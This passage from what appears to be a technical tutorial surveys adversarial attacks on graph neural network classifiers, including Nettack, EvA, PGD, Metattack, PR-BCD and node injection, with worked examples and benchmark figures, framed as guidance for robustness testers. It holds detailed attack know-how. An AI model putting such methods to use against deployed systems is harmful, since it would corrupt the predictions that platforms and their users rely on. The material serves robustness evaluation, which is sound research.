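More sophisticated attacks use a rule to choose which links to change. An attacker who knows the labels can use DICE, which removes links within classes and adds links between them. In the implementation by Mara and colleagues, each change is equally likely to be a removal or an addition. Rules based on degree (a node's number of links) don't need labels. For example, the attacker can remove links between well-connected and poorly connected nodes, or add links to well-connected ones.

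Mara and colleagues found that when attacks changed 20% of the links before training, rules that use node labels were not significantly stronger than rules that use node degrees. They tested methods that learn from links alone, so the result may not apply to GNNs.

DICE can improve a classifier. It increased the number of misclassified nodes in a network of internet companies, where 71% of links join companies of the same class, but reduced that number in a university database with no same-class links. DICE had no links to remove in the database, and each link it added between classes strengthened the pattern that the classifier relied on. A tester should therefore check homophily before choosing a rule. On a strongly heterophilous graph, adding same-class links is probably the better attack.

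### The classification margin

A rule makes the same kind of change whatever the model predicts. To compare individual changes, an attacker needs to know how close each one brings the model to an error. The classification margin measures this. For a node with true class $y$ and model scores $z_c$, it is

$$m = z_y - \max_{c \neq y} z_c$$

The margin is positive if the model classifies the node correctly and negative if it does not. For attacks on single nodes, Mujkanovic and colleagues mostly use logits, the model's outputs before softmax, as scores. Other papers use the probabilities after softmax. The margin has the same sign with both kinds of score, but the sizes are not comparable.

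### Trying every flip

The greedy brute-force attack of Mujkanovic and colleagues uses the margin directly:

1. List every pair of nodes that includes the target node or one of its neighbours.
2. Flip one pair, run the tested model, record the target's margin and undo the flip. Do this for every pair on the list.
3. Keep the flip that gave the lowest margin.
4. Stop if the target is now misclassified or the budget is used up. Otherwise return to step 1 with the changed graph.

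In the five-user network, Ann's scores are 0.70 for sport and 0.30 for music, so the margin is 0.40. Nine of the ten possible pairs include Ann or one of Ann's friends. The simplified one-layer GCN from the first section gives these margins:

| Flip | Ann's margin afterwards |
|---|---|
| Add Ann–Dan | 0.12 |
| Remove Ann–Ben | 0.14 |
| Add Ann–Eva | 0.18 |
| Remove Ann–Carla | 0.23 |
| Add Ben–Dan or Ben–Eva | 0.36 |
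| Add Carla–Dan or Carla–Eva | 0.37 |
| Remove Ben–Carla | 0.50 |

The attack adds the friendship with Dan. In the next round, the best flip is to remove the friendship between Ann and Ben. This lowers the margin to −0.13, so the model now classifies Ann as a music fan.

Removing both of Ann's real friendships would be a better pair of flips. It leaves only Ann's own posts, with a margin of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.20. The greedy attack misses this pair because adding Dan looked best on its own and used up the first flip. The miss is harmless here, since the prediction changes anyway, but with a tighter budget or a more confident model it could make the attack fail.

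Despite this weakness, brute force was the most effective attack on single nodes in tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues, who report that Nettack and a gradient-based attack rarely beat it. Brute force also adapts to any defence automatically, because it runs the defended model.

The drawback is the number of runs. For a Cora paper with four links, the list has about 13,500 pairs, so four flips take about 54,000 runs.

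### Nettack

Nettack avoids these runs by scoring flips on a simpler model. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced it, and Zhuang and Al Hasan later used it for their attack scenario. The attacker trains a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity between its layers. Its scores are

$$\hat{A}^2 X W$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, $X$ the features and $W$ a single matrix of trained weights. For each allowed link flip, Nettack computes what the target's margin on the surrogate would be afterwards. This is fast because the target's scores depend on only one row of $\hat{A}^2$, which is zero for every node more than two steps away, and because Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of the row without recomputing the matrix. Nettack also scores the feature changes,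 makes whichever change lowers the margin most, and repeats until it has used the budget.

Two constraints are meant to keep the changes inconspicuous. The degree distribution must stay statistically close to the original, and any added word must often occur together with the paper's existing words. Without the second constraint, Nettack added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models. Mujkanovic and colleagues leave out the degree constraint because earlier work found that it hardly affects an attack's success.

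Zügner and colleagues allowed two more changes than the target has links, and retrained the tested model on the changed graph. The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN still classified correctly. Cora-ML is a version of Cora with 2,810 papers, and PolBlogs is a network of political blogs.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Random links to other classes | 61 | 60 | 36 |
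| FGSM (a simple gradient method) | 3 | 7 | 41 |
| Nettack | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Nettack, changing only neighbours | 67 | 62 | 86 |

On Cora-ML, random links to nodes of other classes made the GCN misclassify about a third of the targets it had classified correctly, while Nettack made it misclassify nearly all of them. On PolBlogs, the random links did more harm than the gradient method, probably because PolBlogs has only two classes, so all the false neighbours belong to the same wrong class instead of being split among six, as on Cora-ML.

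Nettack's budget is large enough to remove every real link of the target and add two false ones, so its near-total success does not mean that a GCN fails after a couple of changes. On average, about three changes were enough to make the surrogate model fail. Nettack was much less effective when it could change only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself.

Nettack remains in use. Ngo and colleagues included it in their 2026 benchmark, where its results sometimes varied widely between repetitions. In one setting, it caused an average of 49.6% of the targets to be misclassified, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

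Papers disagree on whether Nettack uses gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues call it gradient-free, while the paper on EvA, the attack described next, groups it with methods that use gradients to approximate changes. Both descriptions have some basis. Nettack scores link flips by computing the actual result, without a derivative, so it is gradient-free in a test that changes only links. It scores feature changes with a derivative of the surrogate's margin, but because the surrogate is linear in the features, the derivative for a given rival class equals the exact effect of changing a 0 to a 1.

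The attacker needs the graph, the features and the training labels, so this is not a query attack, and the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) classifies it as gray-box.

### EvA

Greedy attacks commit to one flip at a time. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, instead improve whole sets of flips with a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps good candidates, combines them and adds random variation. EvA is mainly a global attack, aimed at the accuracy over all test nodes, and works as follows:

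1. Number every pair of nodes in the graph. A candidate is a list of these numbers, and each number means that EvA flips that pair.
2. Draw 1,024 random lists. Every pair has to include at least one of the attacked nodes.
3. Apply each list to the clean graph, run the model, and record its accuracy on the attacked nodes. The lower the accuracy, the better the list.
4. Keep the best lists. To choose each parent for a new list, draw two lists at random and take the better one.
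5. Cut the two parents at random places and join alternating pieces. The standard setting is 30 cuts.
6. Mutate the new lists by replacing each entry, with a probability of 1%, with another pair. One end of the new pair has to be an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly.
7. Return to step 3, for 500 rounds in total.

Suppose the budget is three flips. One parent is (Ann–Dan, Ben–Eva, Carla–Dan) and the other is (Ann–Ben, Ann–Carla, Dan–Eva). A cut after the first entry can produce (Ann–Dan, Ann–Carla, Dan–Eva). Mutation might then replace Dan–Eva with Ann–Ben, leaving Ann with Dan as her only friend.

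EvA doesn't need to check the budget separately, because each list has exactly as many places as there are allowed flips, and neither joining nor mutation adds places. If a list contains the same pair twice, EvA flips it once, so the list uses less than its budget. Storing only the flipped pairs also saves memory. Cora-ML has 3.9 million possible pairs, but a list contains at most a few hundred.

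Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared EvA with PR-BCD, a strong gradient-based attack explained in the next section. They tested GCN, GAT, two GNNs that spread information over many steps (APPNP and GPRGNN), Soft-Median-GDC, and models trained on attacked graphs. The graphs were Cora-ML, Citeseer, PubMed, OGB-arXiv and two Amazon product networks. In the main tests, they trained the models on a part of the graph without the test nodes and attacked them after training. The attack budget is a percentage of the links that touch the attacked nodes.

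The table gives the accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML, which was 81.1% without an attack. In the last two columns, no attack may increase any node's number of links by more than half.

| Budget | PR-BCD | EvA | PR-BCD, degree limit | EvA, degree limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.4 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| 2% | 73.2 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 69.8 |
| 5% | 66.5 | 53.0 | 71.1 | 60.2 |
| 10% | 58.5 | 42.0 | 64.4 | 56.1 |
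| 20% | 47.2 | 35.4 | 57.4 | 52.9 |

EvA's lead is largest in the middle of the budget range, reaching 16.5 points at a 10% budget. At 1% it is 1.6 points, or about 5 of the 281 test papers. If the test papers have an average number of links, a 5% budget allows roughly 75 flips. With that budget, EvA caused about 79 additional errors, around one per flip, and PR-BCD caused about 41.

The pattern is similar on other graphs. With a 10% budget, EvA reduced GCN accuracy to 42.9% on PubMed and 58.3% on Citeseer, while PR-BCD reduced it to 55.5% and 74.3%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report an average additional drop of about 11% across all their experiments. Soft-Median-GDC was the most robust model. Both attacks needed a budget of at least 20% to push it below the MLP baseline, while EvA needed about 5% for many other models.

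EvA's lead nearly disappeared in the transductive setting, where the test nodes are in the graph during training. The three attacks compared reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 58.7–60.8% at a 15% budget and 56.1–57.4% at a 20% budget. Testers therefore have little reason to expect EvA to be much stronger than a good gradient-based attack in this setting.

### Why search can win

A gradient measures how the loss changes when a link becomes very slightly stronger, but a flip takes the link from 0 to 1 in one step. Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient against the true change in the surrogate's loss and found that even the signs sometimes differed. A gradient also scores each link separately, so it misses combinations, as brute force did with Ann's two real friendships. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found many pairs of flips in Cora-ML that move the loss in one direction when made separately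 and in the opposite direction when made together.

Their attacks on single nodes fit this explanation. PR-BCD did better than EvA with one flip, but EvA did better from two flips on. With up to ten flips, EvA failed on 2 nodes and PR-BCD on 16. For a single flip, brute force would be better than either, since it can test every candidate.

Much of EvA's strength comes from optimising accuracy directly. Accuracy has no useful gradient, because it stays constant until a prediction changes and then jumps. Gradient-based attacks therefore need a smooth substitute, such as cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Cross-entropy keeps rising as an already misclassified node becomes more wrong, so an attack that maximises it can waste edge flips on such nodes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested this by modifying an older genetic attack based on cross-entropy. With a 10% budget on Cora-ML, the older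 attack left accuracy at 76.9%. Changing only the mutation rule to EvA's lowered this to 68.8%, changing only the score to accuracy lowered it to 48.3%, and making both changes gave EvA's 42.0%.

The substitute loss can be only part of the explanation, because PR-BCD already uses one that largely avoids this waste. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest that PR-BCD also gets stuck in local optima, sets of flips that no small change improves. On PubMed, EvA and PR-BCD did about equally well with less than a minute of computing time. With more time and memory, EvA kept improving, while PR-BCD hardly did.

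Optimising accuracy does not work when the target is a single node, because accuracy is then either 0 or 1. Every unsuccessful list of changes gets the same value, so the search is no better than random guessing. EvA therefore uses a smooth function of the margin for single nodes. An attacker who sees only the predicted class, without the class scores, could not compute this function.

### Where search becomes too expensive

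With its usual settings, EvA tests 1,024 candidates in each of 500 rounds, so each attack runs the model 512,000 times. The next table compares how much computation is needed to attack one Cora paper that has four links when the attack changes four links.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Runs of the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Nothing | 0 |
| DICE | Graph and labels | 0 |
| Nettack | Graph, features and training labels | 0 |
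| Greedy brute force | Graph and class scores | About 54,000 |
| EvA | Graph and class scores | 512,000 |

Attacking one node by brute force takes about a tenth of the computation that EvA needs, but EvA needs less for a global attack. On Cora-ML, about 750,000 pairs of papers include at least one of the 281 test papers, so brute force would need about 750,000 runs for each flip, while EvA needs 512,000 for the whole attack.

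Large graphs are difficult for EvA too. OGB-arXiv has 14 billion possible node pairs, and random lists of pairs rarely contain useful ones. With a 1% budget, EvA lowered a GCN's accuracy to 66.9%, slightly less effective than PR-BCD, which lowered it to 66.3%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues then split the test nodes into 98 groups and attacked them one after another, keeping the changes from each attack for the next. This lowered the accuracy to 61.1%, but took about 1.3 million model runs (45 candidates × 300 rounds × 98 groups). Splitting the nodes also helped PR-BCD, so a fair comparison has to use it for both attacks.

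A poisoning attack with EvA would have to retrain the model in each of its 512,000 runs, which would take about six days at one second per run. Attackers usually avoid this retraining by finding the changes against a fixed model, as Zügner and colleagues did with their surrogate.

### Attacks with few queries

A tester who owns the model can easily do the runs in the last table. For an outsider, each run is a query that requires changing the real network, waiting for the new prediction and perhaps undoing the change. A platform would probably notice half a million such attempts. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that EvA's number of queries can be unrealistic and leave a version that needs fewer to future work.

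Research on images shows that genetic search can work with few queries. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared it with ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from queries. ZOO needs two queries per input value, or 536,406 for one full gradient of a 299 × 299 image with three colour channels, so in practice it estimates only a few values at a time. Genetic search needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO on such images.

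Much of the recent work on query attacks on graphs concerns node injection, in which the attacker adds new nodes without changing existing ones. This suits a social network, where an attacker can open an account but can't edit other users' friendships. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) presents TIRBA, which adds a single node with a single link to the target. TIRBA queries the model for the target's class probabilities, then generates features for the new node, steering them towards the average features of the second most likely class. It then queries the model again and uses the increase in the model's loss as a reward to learn to generate better features.

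The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified. G2A2C is an earlier query attack that also learns from rewards, and PGD is gradient-based.

| Injected node | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 23.7 |
| Random | 23.7 | 62.8 |
| G2A2C | 33.1 | 81.2 |
| PGD | 48.0 | 69.2 |
| TIRBA | 63.8 | 88.8 |

Comparison with the random baseline shows that nearly all of the damage on Cora comes from choosing the features well. On PubMed, a random node already causes 39 of the 65 additional points, so the 88.8% is due more to how easily any new neighbour disrupts the model than to TIRBA.

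Lan and Yuan say TIRBA's main advance is choosing features and links jointly. But the comparison with a budget of one link tests only the features, because that link always goes to the target. TIRBA also generates feature values between 0 and 1 and uses only a penalty to discourage a large total. For a graph like Cora, whose features record whether a word is present, a tester should round the values to 0 or 1 and check that their total is within the budget before scoring the attack.

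The comparison fixes the number of nodes and links but not the number of queries, which is the main limit on an outside attacker. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) handles this better by giving G2A2C the same maximum number of queries per node as its own method. The best way to report results would be a curve of the misclassification rate after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, since an attack that is strongest after 10,000 queries may be useless to someone who can make only 100.

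*PEANUT* (2026) avoids a long search by calculating its changes from the model's final node representations, the lists of numbers the model computes for each node. It needs neither a surrogate nor repeated queries, but few outsiders could see those representations. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), an injection attack on GNNs that process text with a language model, instead queries the tested model directly.

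### What these attacks add to a benchmark

Many defences contain steps that cannot be differentiated, such as deleting every link below a similarity threshold. A gradient-based attack may fail on such a defence merely because the gradients are missing or misleading. Brute force and EvA need only the model's output, so they can attack these defences without being modified. Alzantot and colleagues attacked image classifiers without gradients and got past defences that compress or randomly alter the input before classifying it.

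An attack that uses no gradients can still fail if it does not test its changes on the defended model. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that Nettack did poorly against SVD-GCN because it used its budget on links that the defence then filtered out. Nettack had scored the flips on a surrogate model without the filter. An attack that runs the defended model would measure no effect from such flips and try others.

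Search can also target properties other than accuracy. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA against certificates, which are proofs that no change within a stated budget can alter a given prediction. EvA reduced the share of nodes with such a proof but left the model's accuracy the same, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

Another experiment with EvA simulated an attacker in a position close to that of a real outsider. The attacker controls 1,000 nodes of OGB-arXiv, like someone who has bought 1,000 accounts, and wants to change the predictions for 1,500 others. With a 1% budget, EvA reduced the model's accuracy to 59.3% and PR-BCD reduced it to 64.9%. With a 5% budget, the figures were 53.9% and 54.7%, so EvA's better search helped more when the attacker could change less.

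## Attacks that follow gradients

EvA ran the model 512,000 times to find one set of flips. Computing a gradient takes only one run of the model and one pass backwards through its calculations, and it estimates how much every possible flip would raise the model's error. On Cora, this covers 3.7 million pairs of nodes at once. The estimates can be wrong, and the attacks below differ mainly in how they deal with that.

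### The two optimisation problems

Let the matrix $P$ have a 1 for every pair of nodes that the attacker flips and a 0 elsewhere, and let $A \oplus P$ be the graph after the flips. In an evasion attack, the attacker chooses at most $\Delta$ flips to maximise $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ while the weights $\theta^*$ stay fixed, as in the formula in the first section. In a poisoning attack the weights depend on the flips:

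$$\max_{P}\; \ell_{\text{attack}}\left(f_{\theta^*(P)}(A \oplus P, X),\, y\right) \quad \text{with } \theta^*(P) = \arg\min_\theta\, \ell_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(A \oplus P, X),\, y\right)$$

Attacking a graph before training is a two-level problem, in which the attacker chooses the graph at the outer level and training minimises its own loss on that graph at the inner level. Trying every combination of edge flips is infeasible whether the attack comes before or after training, since five flips on Cora already allow more than $10^{30}$ combinations.

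### Links between 0 and 1

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but a link such as a friendship either exists or doesn't, so it can't change by a small amount. Attackers therefore use a relaxation, letting each entry of the adjacency matrix take any value between 0 and 1 while they compute. The GCN formula still works because it already treats adjacency entries as weights. A link of strength 0.3 adds 0.3 to the link count of each node it connects and passes on less information than a whole link.

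Gradient attacks take more work on other models, such as graph transformers, in which a node can draw on nodes it has no link to. These models often use the length of the shortest path between two nodes, which jumps when a link appears. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) replaces these distances with smooth ones. A link of strength 0.1 gets a length of 1/0.1 = 10, so weak links rarely lie on a shortest path. The smooth model must give the same predictions as the real one on any graph where every link has strength 1. A tester can easily check this on the clean graph before starting an attack.

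### FGA and its ranking errors

The fast gradient attack (FGA) computes the gradient once, on the clean graph. It reverses the sign for existing links, since removing a link lowers its value, and then flips the $\Delta$ node pairs with the highest scores together. Some papers use the related name FGSM for a greedy version that flips one pair, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

Ann's network shows how the ranking can go wrong. Suppose Ann gets a new friendship with Eva of strength $w$. Ann's $\tilde{d}$ becomes $3+w$ and Eva's becomes $2+w$, so in the simplified one-layer GCN Ann's margin is

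$$m(w) = \frac{-0.2}{3+w} + \frac{1.4}{\sqrt{3(3+w)}} - \frac{0.6\,w}{\sqrt{(3+w)(2+w)}}$$

The numerators are differences between the sport and music shares: −0.2 for Ann, 1.4 for Ben and Carla together, and −0.6 for Eva. The slope at $w = 0$ is −0.30, so the gradient predicts that adding a whole link would lower the margin by 0.30. The true drop is 0.22, because each further increase in $w$ has less effect than the one before. For removing Ben, the gradient instead underestimates the drop, as the table shows.

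| Flip | Drop predicted by the gradient | True drop |
|---|---|---|
| Add Ann–Dan | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Add Ann–Eva | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Remove Ann–Ben | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Remove Ann–Carla | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The gradient ranks adding Eva above removing Ben, although removing Ben does more harm. With a budget of two flips, FGA adds Dan and Eva, which lowers the margin to −0.04. Brute force reached −0.13 with the same budget, and the best pair of flips reaches −0.20. FGA still succeeds here, but it would fail against a slightly more confident model.

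Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, propose averaging the gradient over several link strengths. With strengths of 0.5 and 1, the predicted drops become 0.19 for adding Eva and 0.21 for removing Ben, which is the right order. Running the model with and without the link would be simpler for a single pair, but averaging covers a whole batch of pairs in one backward pass. The method still shortlists candidates by the ordinary gradient, so it can miss a good flip whose effect that gradient badly underestimates.

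Gradients also depend on the surrogate's random starting weights. Liu and colleagues retrained a surrogate 500 times and recorded the gradients of two links, which averaged about 0.004 for the first and 0.007 for the second. Attacking the second link was more effective, but the first had the larger gradient in some runs. Averaging gradients over several surrogates reduces this problem. Adding part of the previous round's gradient to the current one also helps and takes less computation.

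### PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and commits to whole flips only at the end. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted it to links as follows:

1. Give every pair of nodes a value $p$ between 0 and 1, which says how far to flip it.
2. Run the model on the partly flipped graph and compute the gradient of the attack loss.
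3. Move every $p$ a step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the values back into the budget. If they add up to more than $\Delta$ after clipping to the range from 0 to 1, subtract the same amount $\mu$ from all of them before clipping, so that they add up to exactly $\Delta$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 200 times.
6. Treat each $p$ as the probability of a flip and draw 20 sets of whole flips. Discard the sets that exceed the budget and keep the most damaging of the rest.

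Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$p \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(p + \alpha\, \nabla_p\, \ell_{\text{attack}} - \mu\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. For Ann, with a budget of one flip, all values at zero and $\alpha = 2$, the first step gives 0.76 for adding Dan, 0.60 for adding Eva, 0.33 for removing Ben and 0.22 for removing Carla. That is too much, so the projection subtracts about 0.23 from each. It leaves 0.53, 0.37, 0.10 and 0. The next gradient comes from this mixed graph, so it takes the other changes into account, and PGD can still withdraw a change that looked good at first.

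On Cora, with a fixed GCN and attacks allowed to change up to 5% of the links, PGD raised the misclassification rate from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy gradient attack raised it to 25.2%, and DICE to only 18.9%.

### The relaxation gap

The relaxation gap is the difference between the loss an attack reaches with fractional links and the loss after each link is made either fully present or absent. Suppose Ann's network contained ten users exactly like Dan. With a budget of one flip, PGD could link Ann to each of them with a strength of 0.1, which would lower the margin to 0.078. One whole link lowers it only to 0.123. The gap is 0.045 because the first tenth of a link lowers the margin by more than a tenth of what a whole link does.

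Drawing whole flips from these values gives no link 35% of the time and exactly one link 39% of the time, and the remaining draws exceed the budget. A single draw would usually fail, but twenty draws will almost certainly include a set with one link. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, therefore add one non-random candidate, the set of $\Delta$ pairs with the largest values.

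Mujkanovic and colleagues list the relaxation gap among the main drawbacks of PGD. *From Bi-Level to One-Level* (2022), which covers attacks on anomaly detectors, also warns that converting fractional links back to whole ones can weaken an attack. A tester can measure the gap by recording the loss just before and after the final draw.

### Metattack

FGA and PGD, as described so far, attack a fixed model. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, introduced Metattack for poisoning. It treats the graph as a setting of the training procedure and asks how the error after training would change with each link. If training takes $T$ steps and ends with the weights $\theta_T$, the gradient has two parts:

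$$\frac{d\,\ell_{\text{attack}}}{dA} = \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

The first part is the direct effect of a link on the predictions, as in evasion. The second is its effect on what the model learns. To compute it, the attacker has to work backwards through every training step, since each step used the graph. The full procedure is:

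1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph and use it to predict the labels of the unlabelled nodes, because the attacker doesn't know the true ones.
2. Train a fresh surrogate for 100 steps on the current graph, keeping a record of all its weights.
3. Compute the gradient through the whole of this training, using the error on the predicted labels as the attack loss.
4. Flip the pair with the highest score and return to step 2, until the budget is used up.

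The table gives the percentage of nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on a graph with 5% of its links changed. The attack in the third row uses a gradient that leaves out how the links affect the weights.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Direct effect only | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| Metattack | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

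Almost all of the damage depended on the second part of the gradient. In another experiment that supports this, Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the links in Cora-ML and then swapped weights between the models trained on the clean and poisoned graphs. Weights from the clean graph classified 85% of the nodes correctly on the clean graph and 83% on the poisoned one, but weights from the poisoned graph reached only 52% on the clean graph. Metattack's graphs are therefore a poor test of evasion, because they barely harm a fixed model and would make it look robust.

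Metattack is sensitive to its settings. Using 10 training steps instead of 100 lowered the misclassification rate to 29.9% on Citeseer and 17.4% on PolBlogs, but raised it to 29.7% on Cora-ML. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the popular Adam optimiser can weaken the attack and plain gradient descent can strengthen it.

Because Metattack flips one pair at a time, it also rarely undoes an early mistake. *Everything Perturbed All at Once* (2023) instead relaxes all links together and approximates the effect on the weights. Xu and colleagues alternated between small updates to the weights and to the links. On retrained models, their attack did slightly better than Metattack on Cora (30.8% against 29.6%) and worse on Citeseer (37.5% against 39.7%). Mujkanovic and colleagues found such alternation weaker than choosing flips for an evasion attack and then retraining on the changed graph. They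 also found that attacks using gradients through training almost always beat both. Their Meta-PGD combines these gradients with PGD's small steps.

### PR-BCD and large graphs

PGD and Metattack store a value for every pair of nodes, so doubling the number of nodes quadruples the memory they need. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit for Metattack at roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. For OGB-arXiv, the full adjacency matrix alone takes 115 GB, and Geisler and colleagues estimate that PGD would need around 1 TB.

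An alternative is projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD). Nearly all node pairs end up with a value of zero, so PR-BCD does not need to store them.

1. Draw a random block of candidate pairs, for example 10 million.
2. Take one PGD step, including the projection, for these pairs only.
3. Keep the pairs whose values are above zero and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half of the block is above zero, drop the lowest values, so that at least half of the block is always new.
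4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and continue with smaller steps.
5. Draw whole flips, as in PGD.

The memory that the attack adds now depends on the size of the block. Geisler and colleagues measured these requirements for attacks on a GCN:

| Graph | Full adjacency matrix | Pairs per block | Memory for PR-BCD | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 32 MB | 1 million | 0.34 GB | 0.12 s |
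| PubMed | 1.6 GB | 2.5 million | 0.89 GB | 0.32 s |
| OGB-arXiv | 115 GB | 10 million | 4.29 GB | 1.55 s |

On OGB-arXiv, a block holds 0.07% of all pairs, so 400 rounds of replacement can cover at most about 28% of them. That coverage is usually enough, because an attacker needs to find many harmful flips but doesn't need the most harmful ones. On Cora-ML, PR-BCD did about as well as full PGD over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on OGB-arXiv, where more rounds could make up for a smaller block.

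The tested model's memory use then becomes the limit. A three-layer GCN on Products needs about 30 GB just to train. PR-BCD could still attack it, and flipping roughly 2% of the links lowered its accuracy to below 60%, about the level of an MLP. Geisler and colleagues scaled attacks on single nodes to a citation graph with 111 million papers by using PPRGo, a GNN that gathers information from a short list of important nodes in one step. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) combines PR-BCD's blocks with gradients computed through training, which makes poisoning possible on larger graphs.

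Geisler and colleagues also built a greedy version, GR-BCD, which flips the best pairs of each block immediately. Against a GCN on Cora-ML with a 10% budget, it was slightly stronger than PR-BCD, leaving an accuracy of 61.9% compared with 63.5%. When they attacked Soft-Median-GDC directly, PR-BCD was stronger, leaving 69.0% compared with 74.9% for GR-BCD. A tester who tries only greedy attacks could therefore overrate a defence, even if these attacks work well on the undefended baseline.

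### What the attacker maximises

Accuracy has no useful gradient, so every attack in this section needs a substitute loss. The negative margin works well for a single target node. The choice of loss makes a large difference in a global attack, which has to divide one budget among many nodes.

Many early global attacks maximised cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class. In a graph with two classes, a model might misclassify one node, with $p_y = 0.05$, and narrowly classify another correctly, with $p_y = 0.55$. Lowering the first node's $p_y$ to 0.01 raises cross-entropy by $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ but changes no prediction. Lowering the second node's to 0.45 causes a new error but raises cross-entropy by only 0.20. An attack that maximises cross-entropy can therefore waste flips on nodes that are already misclassified, as the last section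 described. Geisler and colleagues observed this on PubMed with a 1% budget, and on large graphs they often saw the loss rise while accuracy stayed the same.

They compared several alternatives, in which $m$ is again the margin computed from the logits:

- The clipped margin, $\min(-m, 0)$, stops rewarding the attack once a node is wrong. But it pushes equally hard on all correct nodes, including confident ones that the budget can't flip.
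- Masked cross-entropy is the ordinary cross-entropy averaged over only the nodes that are still correct.
- The tanh margin, $\tanh(-m)$, is steepest at $m = 0$, where a prediction is about to change. Its slope falls to 0.42 at a margin of 1 and to 0.01 at a margin of 3, on either side of zero.

The first two losses have another problem in PGD. Once a node is misclassified, the gradient no longer raises the values of the links responsible, but the projection keeps subtracting $\mu$ from them. The values shrink until the node is classified correctly again, and the attack has to start over on it. The tanh margin still has a small gradient after the prediction changes, which keeps the node misclassified.

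The next table gives the accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML under PGD, in percent. The clean accuracy was 82.7%.

| Budget | Cross-entropy | Clipped margin | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.5 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| 5% | 76.7 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 72.6 |
| 10% | 72.0 | 75.1 | 73.6 | 66.2 |
| 25% | 61.8 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 53.7 |

The clipped margin did worse than cross-entropy at every budget, so ignoring nodes that are already misclassified is not enough by itself. Geisler and colleagues reported in 2021 that better losses can double the strength of an attack. With the greedy attack and a 10% budget, masked cross-entropy doubled the drop from 9.1 to 18.6 points. The gain is largest when the budget is small, because the attacker then has no changes to waste. In this table, the tanh margin causes 2.5 times the drop of cross-entropy at a 1% budget but only 1.4 times at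 25%.

Later work has mostly kept the tanh margin. Mujkanovic and colleagues use either it or a margin of probabilities for global attacks. But it isn't always the best choice. Geisler and colleagues found that a loss with more weight on confident nodes was stronger at large budgets. When they computed PGD's flips on a GCN and transferred them to Soft-Median-GDC at a 10% budget, cross-entropy also did more harm than the tanh margin, leaving accuracy at 74.5% rather than 75.8%. EvA has since outperformed PR-BCD on several graphs, even when PR-BCD used a better loss. Zhang and colleagues also used a version of PGD for their optimised changes on Cora, with the average change in the model's output as its loss.

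### When to use a gradient attack and how to check it

Gradient attacks are the right first choice for large graphs, large budgets and poisoning, where search requires too many runs of the model or too much retraining. PR-BCD takes about 500 rounds whether the budget is ten flips or a thousand. For a few flips around one node, brute force is usually feasible and more reliable. Testing a model without usable gradients requires either a search or a modified attack.

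A weak result may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was run badly. These checks help to tell the two apart:

- **Steps.** Plot the loss over the rounds. If it is still rising at the end, the attack needs more of them. Then double the number of rounds and see whether accuracy falls further.
- **Restarts.** Run the attack with several random seeds and report the strongest result along with the spread. For PR-BCD, try a larger block as well.
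- **Budget.** The loss should rise with the budget, because every set of flips that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. If PGD does less harm with 10% of the links than with 5%, the larger run has failed. It is also worth trying an absurdly large budget. When Geisler and colleagues allowed as many flips as Cora-ML has links, a GCN's accuracy fell to 14%. A model that stays accurate under such an attack either ignores the graph or has not faced a working attack.
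- **Loss and accuracy.** If the loss rises and accuracy doesn't fall, try another loss. If the damage disappears in the final draw, the relaxation gap is the likely cause, and more draws may help.
- **Baselines.** Compare the attack with random flips and DICE at the same budget, and for single nodes with brute force on a small sample.

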